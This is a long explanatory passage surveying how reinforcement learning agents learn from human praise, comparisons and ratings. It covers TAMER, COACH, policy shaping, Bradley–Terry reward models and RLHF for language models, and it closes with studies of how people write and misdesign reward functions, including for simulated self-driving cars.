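They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. "Bad" dogs walked straight through those cells, "alright" dogs avoided them by a longer route than necessary, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. Each person saw one kind of dog behave in its usual way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route. People rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

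| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People who had watched the dog behave badly praised the same step that the others criticized. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than following the agent's current policy. If the robot always crosses the rug, moving up instead has an advantage of 3.12, which is how much the owner loses when it crosses, so the move deserves strong praise. Once the robot always takes the detour, the same move has an advantage of zero.

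The ratings only partly support this reading. An "alright" dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, but it received the harshest average rating. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant. The teachers in Ho and colleagues' study also kept praising correct steps after seven perfect days, when the advantage would have been zero. People take the agent's past behaviour into account, but they do not seem to calculate an advantage.

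The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In a standard actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates whether each result was better or worse than expected. In COACH, the person takes the critic's place. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and after each piece of feedback f the program changes them by

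Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Here π(s,a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The gradient ∇π(s,a) is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest, and the learning rate α sets the size of the change. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely. Dividing by the probability compensates for the agent receiving more feedback on actions it takes more often.

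If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates lead to a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might still be better. The proof also holds if a person is too generous by the same amount for every action in a state, because the errors cancel on average. Praise that a trained agent still receives may therefore do little harm, as long as the person is equally generous about its mistakes.

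The team tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot made a decision every 0.033 seconds. A co-author trained it with a games controller, using signals of +1, +4 and −1. It learned five behaviours, including following a ball and backing away from one, in under two minutes each. For one behaviour, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder. A single reward of +4, which the program applied to a long stretch of past actions, taught the robot to go to the cylinder by itself.

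TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours on the same robot but failed at the two that combined several steps, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer used a rapid burst of rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, and then taught it to move forward near the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it moved forward. TAMER had treated this reward as the new correct judgement of staying still. Because the reward was smaller than the earlier burst, the predicted judgement fell below the one for moving forward. Under COACH, any praise makes an action more likely. The comparison helps explain how the algorithms work, but its only trainer was an expert who knew what COACH needed.

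Arumugam and colleagues later combined the method with a neural network. Their version, Deep COACH (2019), learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from screen images and 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback.

### Using feedback and the environment's reward together

TAMER and COACH can both work without any reward from the environment. Where there is one, Knox and Stone suggested using human feedback to learn quickly at first and the environment's reward to improve the policy later. In follow-up work, they tried eight ways of combining the two. According to Griffith and colleagues, two methods consistently did best:

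- Action biasing adds the person's feedback to the agent's estimate of each action's value, but only while the agent is choosing what to do. The estimates themselves come from the environment's reward.
- Control sharing sometimes lets the action with the best feedback decide the move, and otherwise leaves the choice to the agent's usual method.

In both cases, the person's influence fades when the feedback stops, and the reward the agent learns from never changes. The feedback therefore affects what the agent tries without making a loop look valuable in the long run. PIES, which replaces the faulty method of converting advice into a potential, relies on the same principle.

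Action biasing still has to convert "right" or "wrong" into an amount of reward, and that amount can be arbitrary. Griffith and colleagues tuned ordinary reward shaping for small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. Winning was worth 500 points in both games, but the best value for one piece of feedback was 100 points in Pac-Man and 1 point in Frogger.

Their own method, policy shaping, avoids the conversion by treating feedback as evidence about which action is best. Suppose a person's signals are correct with probability C, and let D be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action in a given state. The probability that the action is optimal is then

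C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

With C = 0.8, one net approval gives 0.80 and two give 0.94. The formula is Bayes' rule starting from even odds, so each net approval multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C), which is 4 here. If C were 0.55, the person would be little better than a coin toss, and two net approvals would give only 0.60.

Even odds are too high when only one of many actions is right, so the algorithm also takes the other actions into account. With four actions and no earlier feedback, one approval raises the approved action's probability from 25% to 57%, and a second raises it to 84%. The agent also uses the environment's reward to estimate how likely each action is to be best, and multiplies these estimates by the probabilities from feedback.

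Griffith and colleagues compared the methods using a simulated teacher. Each method's score was the fraction it achieved, over 300 games, of the possible improvement on an agent with no feedback. With constant, correct feedback, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while action biasing scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, action biasing did better in Pac-Man (0.25 against 0.13) and policy shaping did better in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09). With feedback barely better than chance, control sharing did much worse in Pac-Man than an agent with no feedback, while policy shaping did about as well as that agent.

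That robustness depends partly on information a real system would not have. Policy shaping received the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. The simulated teacher also knew the best action in every state and made its mistakes at random.

### One press, three agents

In the earlier example, the robot is in the bottom left cell, with the rug to its right. Only moving up or right would change its position, and it has no preference between the two. It moves up, and the owner presses the approval button.

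A TAMER robot predicted a judgement of 0 for both moves. The press is worth 1, so the prediction was 1 too low. If the program corrects half of each error, the prediction for moving up rises to 0.5, so the robot will move up next time. A COACH robot with a learning rate of 1 and a simple two-action policy raises the probability of moving up from 50% to 73%. Policy shaping with C = 0.8 puts the probability that moving up is best at 80%.

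Suppose the owner approves of the same move again, and then on a third occasion presses "bad" by mistake.

| | After one approval | After two | After the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER: predicted judgement of moving up | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.13 |
| COACH: probability of moving up | 73% | 82% | 77% |
| Policy shaping: probability that up is best | 80% | 94% | 80% |

The mistake makes the TAMER robot switch to the rug, because its prediction for moving up is now −0.13, less than the 0 it still predicts for moving right. If it learned more slowly, correcting only a tenth of each error, its prediction would end at 0.07 and it would still go up. In policy shaping, a disapproval cancels one approval, however recent the disapproval is, so the robot is slow to abandon a well-supported belief. This slowness is a drawback if the owner has really changed their mind.

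Policy shaping would normally also use the environment's reward, which on this floor does not account for the rug and favours crossing it. If the robot is 90% confident from experience that moving right is best, one approval of moving up raises the combined probability that up is best to 31%, two raise it to 64% and three to 88%. If the robot were 99.9% confident, the owner would need to approve moving up about five times just to make the two moves equally likely to be best.

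Multiplying the probabilities in this way is correct for combining two independent pieces of evidence about the same fact. But here the robot's experience is evidence about the best move under the proxy reward, while the owner's approvals are evidence about the best move under the true reward. The result is a compromise between the two that depends on how much evidence there is for each.

### When the person says nothing

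People don't respond to every action. TAMER, COACH and policy shaping all leave their estimates unchanged when the person is silent. In COACH, silence can naturally be read as a signal of zero, which means the action was about as good as usual.

An agent can learn more than that from silence if it knows the trainer's habits. A trainer who praises 70% of correct actions, criticises 10% of wrong ones and never presses the wrong button is silent after 30% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones. If an action had a 50% chance of being right, this trainer's silence lowers that chance to 25%. Silence from a trainer with the opposite habits, who praises 10% of correct actions and criticises 70% of wrong ones, would raise it to 75%.

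Robert Loftin and colleagues found that trainers differ in such habits, and built an algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), that uses these differences. As MacGlashan and colleagues describe it, SABL treats feedback as evidence about the desired policy, as policy shaping does, but its model also includes how often the trainer gives explicit praise and criticism. SABL can estimate these rates during training.

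Several studies have found that people give less feedback as training goes on, which may mean that they are satisfied or just tired. An agent that has learned to interpret silence as disapproval could then count that silence as evidence against behaviour it had already learned correctly.

### Feedback without a button

A system can reduce silence by making feedback easier to give. In *GUIDE* (2024), people rated an agent continuously while they watched it, instead of pressing a button now and then. The system added these ratings to the environment's reward, which was too infrequent to help much on its own. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to imitate each person's ratings so that training could continue after they left. In a study with 50 people, ten minutes of feedback raised the agent's success rate by up to 30 per cent compared with the same agent trained without it. However, because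 GUIDE adds the ratings to the reward, it lacks the protection against loops that TAMER gets from ignoring later rewards.

Some researchers want to do without deliberate feedback. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, review attempts to read feedback from brain activity instead. When a person sees an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a dip in voltage within about 0.3 seconds, followed by a peak within half a second. Because the person does not have to decide to respond, feedback would arrive sooner and be missing much less often. But the signal is mixed with other brain activity, and a program has to be trained to recognise it.

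A person who rates often may still rate inconsistently, giving an action 0.8 early in a session and 0.3 later because they have become stricter or have let their hand drift. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) therefore compares ratings that a person gave within a short period and keeps only which stretch of behaviour they rated higher, ignoring pairs with nearly equal ratings. In one version, reward models learned from many people also vote on each comparison. In three simulated environments, agents trained on these comparisons outperformed agents trained on the raw ratings, and those trained with the voting version also outperformed agents trained on a detailed reward function written by experts.

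## How is a reward function learned from people's comparisons?

TAMER and COACH suit tasks that an agent can learn in minutes, while a person watches. An agent learning a video game from scratch may need thousands of hours of play, which is too long for anyone to watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead trained a second program, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. The agent could then learn from the predictions, and people had to judge less than 1% of what it did. TAMER also predicts judgements, but its agent takes the action with the best prediction, whereas Christiano's agents treat the predictions as rewards and learn to maximise their sum.

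The system repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The program takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't compare them.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far, leaving out the pairs that the person couldn't compare.

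The steps run at the same time, so people keep seeing clips of what the agent has just learned. When the team instead gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, using simulated answers, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. Early clips come from an agent that can hardly play, so a reward model fitted only to them captures just part of the goal.

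The team trained several reward models on different samples of the answers, then showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### From an answer to a number

The reward model gives each step a number. To predict an answer, the program adds up the numbers in each clip, giving totals R₁ and R₂, and calculates

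P(person prefers the first clip) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the rule for a noisily rational person with β set to 1. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If the totals are 3 and 2, the chance that the person prefers the first clip is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 73%. Totals of 103 and 102 give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

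The program then measures its error with a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If they pick the second, it is 1.31, and if they call the clips equal, the program averages the two losses. Training changes the reward model's parameters to reduce the total loss over all the answers. A surprising answer has more influence than an expected one, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the totals has size 0.73 after the unlikely choice and 0.27 after the likely one.

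The formula underestimates how often people make mistakes when the gap between two clips is large. Under the formula, a clip 10 points worse should win only once in about 22,000 comparisons, but people choose the worse clip more often than that, even on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This gives a much worse clip a 5% chance of winning and lowers the 73% above to 71%.

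People compare whole clips, but the reward model must score each step, and many ways of dividing a clip's total reward among its steps fit the same comparisons. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to narrow these down by asking people to label the reasons for their choices. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but its reward model learns to predict the reasons as well as the reward.

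### The experiments of 2017

Contractors gave most of the feedback. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds to judge each comparison. For tasks with a known reward function, the team hid it from the agent and used it only to measure how well the agent performed.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the real reward |
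| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Good in some games, well short of the real reward in others |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Learned to flip, land upright and repeat |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Driving level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Learned, with lapses when the background changed |

The last three tasks had no reward function, and one for a backflip seems very hard to write. Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time.

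In the racing game's normal task of overtaking other cars, human feedback gave better results than the real reward. An agent rarely overtakes by chance, so it seldom earns the real reward, but people favoured any clip in which it made progress. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On most Atari games, human answers were about as useful as simulated ones or slightly less so.

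Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, and team members gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours. The experiments show that a few hours of comparisons can be enough, but they don't show how reliably this works.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people could give them more consistently than scores. In tests with simulated feedback, reward models fitted to comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks than those fitted to exact scores, which varied too widely in size to predict easily. Neither kind of model was consistently better on the Atari games.

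### Total reward or missed reward?

The formula assumes that people compare the total reward inside each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

The six-cell floor can show the difference. In this example, the owner's penalty for the rug is still 5 points and there is no discounting. Two clips start with the robot in the top left cell. In one, it moves two cells right along the top row, which leaves it one move from the dock. In the other, it goes down to its starting cell and back up. Each clip contains two ordinary moves at −1, so the totals are equal and the formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, but most people would surely choose the first.

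Knox and colleagues score a clip by its regret. Where actions have certain results, this is

regret = best return from the clip's first state − (reward inside the clip + best return from its last state)

| | Along the top row | Down and back up |
|---|---|---|
| Best return from the first state | −1 | −1 |
| Reward inside the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best return from the last state | +1 | −1 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |

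If the Bradley–Terry formula uses negative regret instead of total reward, the first clip has an 88% chance of being preferred. The two assumptions can also favour opposite clips. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's reward, so the first car has the higher total.

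Regret is closely related to advantage, which COACH treats human feedback as a measure of, but regret compares actions with the best policy instead of the agent's current one.

To test which assumption fits real answers, the team recruited people online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two. Fifty people supplied 1,812 usable preferences between pairs of short clips. The average loss was 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. These losses mean that the two models gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 54% and 57%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

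The team also used the answers to learn reward functions. With about 180 answers or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving. With about 90 or fewer, the regret assumption led to near-optimal driving more often. The team had collected a second batch of answers specifically to help the total-reward assumption, and without that batch, the policies learned under it did worse than moving at random.

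Using regret also has drawbacks. The person has to recognise good decisions, which is harder for someone who doesn't know the task well. The program has to estimate the best possible return from each state, and those estimates change whenever the learned reward function changes.

### Fitting the wrong assumption

Total reward has a more basic problem, even if people do judge by it. When two clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward for every step raises both totals equally, so the predicted answers stay the same. No number of such comparisons can determine whether an ordinary move is worth −1 or +1. On the six-cell floor, adding 2 to every reward would make an ordinary move worth +1, and the robot would do best by never docking.

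The constant is harmless if every run has the same length, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, but their reason was that an ending can reveal what the task is. Knox and colleagues suspect that the weakness partly explains why so many researchers make every run the same length.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that when people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by total reward, the program learns an estimate of each action's advantage under the best policy. Perfect estimates would match the rewards that the ideal potential produces in reward shaping, with 0 for every correct action. The mistake would then leave the best policy unchanged and even speed up learning.

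Estimated scores contain errors, so a correct move may score slightly above or below 0. If some loop of moves has a positive total, an agent maximising the sum of these scores will repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the run, even in a task where it should keep going. The team compared such agents with ones that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and the loop totals correctly predicted the better agent in 73 of those 75.

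The results may explain why the usual method works despite its doubtful assumption. But they came entirely from simulated preferences, and the bias towards or against ending a run remained. Showing the program what happens after a run ends, with zero reward for each further step, brought the scores for correct moves closer to 0 but did not fully correct them.

### Training people to fit the formula

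In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people answer rather than change the formula. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used the delivery game again, and everyone learned its rewards before comparing any clips. Some people saw each clip's total reward or regret on screen. Others learned to calculate one of these and practised choosing by it. For a third group, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage judgements of total reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage judgements of regret.

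| Method | Intended basis | Did answers move towards it? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Total reward | Yes | No, it was worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Total reward | Slightly | Yes |
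| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the figures is useful only as a test, since anyone who could calculate them would already have the reward function. Training and rewording are practical, but the evidence for them is limited. Each group had nine or ten people, and the team judged the learned rewards by comparing performance curves, without a statistical test. In a version of the game with random teleportation, rewording did not significantly shift answers towards the intended basis.

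In the third row, people who had learned to judge by total reward gave answers that fitted the formula well, yet the program learned a worse reward function from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what can be learned from total reward. A person who strictly follows the formula ignores where each clip ends, and so leaves out information that an untrained person would have included.

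Regret was harder to teach. People who had to learn it and then learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule, and their answers fitted regret no better than untrained people's answers did. There was less room for improvement, though, because untrained people's answers in the new game already fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted total reward.

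### Ratings and groups

A choice between two clips gives very little information, and it doesn't let a person say that both are terrible. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, instead ask people to rate one clip at a time. Their program takes one clip from each rating class and ranks the clips by predicted return. The loss is the mean squared difference between the clips' ranks and their ratings. For example, if a person rated three clips 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The program uses only the order of the ratings, so people don't have to decide how much better "good" is than "neutral".

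Eight people tried the method on one or both of two simulated robot tasks, giving 100 ratings for each task. They chose how many rating classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar rewards in the original task. Agents trained with the method still learned faster and scored higher than agents trained on the same ratings with an earlier rating method. Participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

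Nobody in this study compared pairs of clips, so it can't show whether rating is easier or more useful than comparing. Kharyal and colleagues did use simulated feedback to test their method against three comparison-based ones, and it got higher final scores in four of six tasks. They counted one rating as equal to one comparison, even though a person making a comparison has to watch two clips. Real raters also change their standards over time, which is why Pref-GUIDE turned ratings into comparisons. Research in this field often depends on simulated feedback. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their inventors.

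People can also give more information with each judgement by comparing whole groups of clips. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that arranges an agent's behaviours in a circular tree, with similar ones close together. The user selects two groups, moves any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program turns this judgement into as many pairwise comparisons as there are clips in the larger group. Using every possible pair instead often left agents stuck with mediocre behaviour.

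Ten people experienced in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with this tool and 21 minutes with ordinary comparisons, teaching a one-legged robot to move to the right. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups, but this figure appears to count the pairs that the program generated, so they did not necessarily make 86.7% more decisions. The error rate was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with ordinary comparisons. Agents trained on the grouped judgements earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for agents trained on ordinary comparisons, but with ten participants the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the new tool more efficient but harder to use.

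The choice of clips may matter more than their number. In simulations with a fixed number of preferences, groups of clips chosen by the program gave worse results than ordinary pairs. Groups did better when a simulated user chose them to cover the whole range from bad to good behaviour.

### From clips to written answers

Developers began applying the method to language models in 2019, first for summarising text. Knox and colleagues (2023) trace its use through InstructGPT and ChatGPT, the DeepMind chatbot Sparrow, and Meta's Llama 2. A person compares two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips. The reward model gives each complete response one score, and the same Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into the probability that the person prefers one response to the other.

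The language model then trains on these scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour, where the reward model's predictions become unreliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give the best policy under this arrangement:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / penalty weight)

Suppose the original model was equally likely to give either of two responses, and one scores 1 point higher. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the trained model should give the higher-scoring response e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other. With a weight of 2, the ratio is about 1.6.

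Rearranging the formula gives a response's score as the penalty weight times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so a developer can fit the language model directly to people's choices without a separate reward model, as Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023.

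The dispute over total reward and regret matters less in practice for chatbots. Each "clip" is a single action, and both clips begin from the same prompt, so either assumption leads to the same training procedure. The interpretation differs, because a judgement based on regret would already account for where the response leads the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that developers usually train a chatbot as if each response were the end of the conversation. This is reasonable if people judge by regret, but hard to justify if they judge only the reward in the response itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more when developers train language models on longer sequences of decisions.

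By 2025, comparisons were one of several sources of reward for language models. When a program can check the result, such as the answer to an arithmetic problem, developers can reward correct results without raters or a reward model. Written grading criteria, often called rubrics, extend this approach to tasks without a single checkable answer. Someone writes weighted criteria for each prompt, and a second language model checks which ones a response meets. The reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

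Zhang and colleagues give the example of diagnosing a patient from a list of symptoms. Suppose the rubric gives 5 points for naming the right condition, 4 for recognising an emergency and 1 for mentioning the usual treatment. A response that gets the diagnosis and treatment right but misses the emergency earns 6/10, or 0.6. Unlike a score from a Bradley–Terry reward model, this number comes with a list of what the response got right and wrong. Zhang and colleagues also think explicit criteria are harder to exploit.

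A short rubric may give the same score to a very good response and an excellent one. To separate them, the team had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, compare two strong responses, identify what distinguished them and add that to the rubric as a written criterion. A language model therefore makes the comparison instead of a person. On medical prompts, a small model trained with the original rubrics beat a stronger version of itself 21.7% of the time. With rubrics refined on several varied pairs of responses, it won 34.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these contests, which may have favoured the refined version. However, the model's score on a medical benchmark with criteria curated by experts also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

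## How well do people and language models write reward functions?

A designer who writes the reward function directly needs no comparisons or ratings, but has to choose the right reward values. To judge how well designers do this, researchers need a measure of success separate from the reward, because an agent can earn a high total reward from a bad reward function.

### The reward design problem

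Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the problem a formal definition. It starts with a learning agent, a range of environments the agent might face, a set of reward functions to choose from, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole history. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest score:

best reward = the r that maximises the average of F(history of the agent when it learns from r)

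The agent learns only from r and never sees F. Singh and colleagues had evolution in mind, where success means reproducing but animals also find play and exploration rewarding.

To test the obvious choice for r, which is F itself, they built a world called Hungry-Thirsty, where an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point for every step on which it is not hungry, and a meal satisfies it for only one step. Drinking scores nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with a probability of 10% per step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning one number to each combination of hunger and thirst.

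| Agent's condition | Measure of success | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

Reward functions that rewarded the agent only for not being hungry did very poorly. The best one gave a hungry agent 0.04 less reward per step when it was also thirsty, so it had an immediate reason to drink. With unlimited experience, the agent should learn on its own that drinking makes eating possible, but this agent had one lifetime and a simple learning algorithm. The size of the penalty mattered, because agents rewarded too much for not being thirsty didn't eat often enough.

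In a second experiment, the food was in boxes, and for the first half of the agent's life the boxes were empty. The best reward slightly favoured opening boxes, so the agent had already learned to open them when the food appeared.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) state the general principle in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that the designer of a limited agent can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. The best reward therefore depends on the agent and may change as the agent learns. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) has an expert adapt the reward to the agent's current policy.

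### Trial and error

Singh and colleagues found their reward by exhaustive search, but most designers rely on trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function that way.

This process can produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. They trained agents in Hungry-Thirsty on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents ate. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again.

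They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, this is the fraction of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. Knowing which rewards worked best under one setting barely helped predict which would work best under the other.

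How well a reward function worked also depended on the learning algorithm. Across 107 reward functions, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Those figures exaggerate the gap, because the team picked an extreme case and averaged only ten runs. The gap was smaller but still very large in thirty further runs, which averaged about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C.

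For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 reward functions was the measure of success itself, which gives 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues had found that a different reward worked better than this measure with an older algorithm, but that advantage does not hold for every algorithm.

### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to build the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could. Participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and could earn a $10 bonus for a top-ten result. All the available algorithms could learn with the plain measure of success as the reward, but 97% of participants wrote a more elaborate reward function.

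More than half (53%) of the final reward functions were wrong, meaning that even a perfect learner would have behaved badly in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should earn 1, and that being both was worst and should earn −1. Being only hungry earned 0.3 and being only thirsty earned −0.35. This ranking is sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking forever when the food is nine steps away, as in the hardest layout of the smaller grid that most participants used. Thirst returns about ten steps after a drink, so a typical trip to the food consists of nine steps out at 0.3, one meal at 1 and nine thirsty steps back at −1, for a total of −5.3. Staying at the water for the same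 19 steps earns about 3, even if the agent is thirsty on one step in ten.

Most participants (83%) judged how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. People who train agents with live praise make the same mistake when they reward each good step and create a loop, and expertise evidently doesn't prevent it. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward only as evidence of what its designer wants.

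They also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards, but this evidence is weaker. The 15 include anyone who had tried and rejected a reward function that beat their final choice by 20,000 points with at least one of three algorithms. Over 5,000 training episodes, that amounts to four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode. The results are noisy, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

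They advise defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as an adjustable setting that helps a particular algorithm learn it. Researchers can then compare algorithms on the first version, whatever reward each was trained on.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Hungry-Thirsty has an agreed measure of success, but many real tasks do not. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight checks to the rewards in 19 papers that trained simulated cars, and wrote to the researchers behind ten of the papers for missing details. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

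| What the check looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Reward for a way of driving instead of its outcome | 13 of 19 papers |
| A preference between two trips that people would reverse | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Acceptance of more risk than people would tolerate | 9 of 9 rewards |
| A loophole that agents learn to exploit | One case, a racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
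| Missing considerations, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| The same outcome counted twice | No count |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

One reward in the first group penalised changing lanes. This usually encourages steady driving, but it also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

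For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. A reward written for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed, and loses about 2 for the crash and for leaving its lane, for a total of about 501. The parked car earns 0.

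The third check finds the crash rate at which a reward makes driving exactly as good as staying parked. One of the two rewards that passed the second check was for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 for every fifth of a second, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across:

- crossing in 4 seconds: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- crashing halfway: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1
- waiting until time runs out after 20 seconds: −1

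If the car gets across with probability p, driving and waiting are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.83. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly one attempt in six, or about once every 110 metres. The most cautious of the nine rewards would accept a crash about once per kilometre. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, that is 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. For the intersection reward to demand even that teenager's level of safety, the penalty for a crash would have to be roughly 180,000 instead of 10.

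These calculations use assumed speeds and route lengths, without discounting. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where road safety is irrelevant. Still, the gap is so large that different assumptions would do little to close it.

Small crash penalties have a practical use, because an agent that has just begun to learn crashes constantly and a penalty of 180,000 would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This again keeps the definition of the task separate from the help given to the learner.

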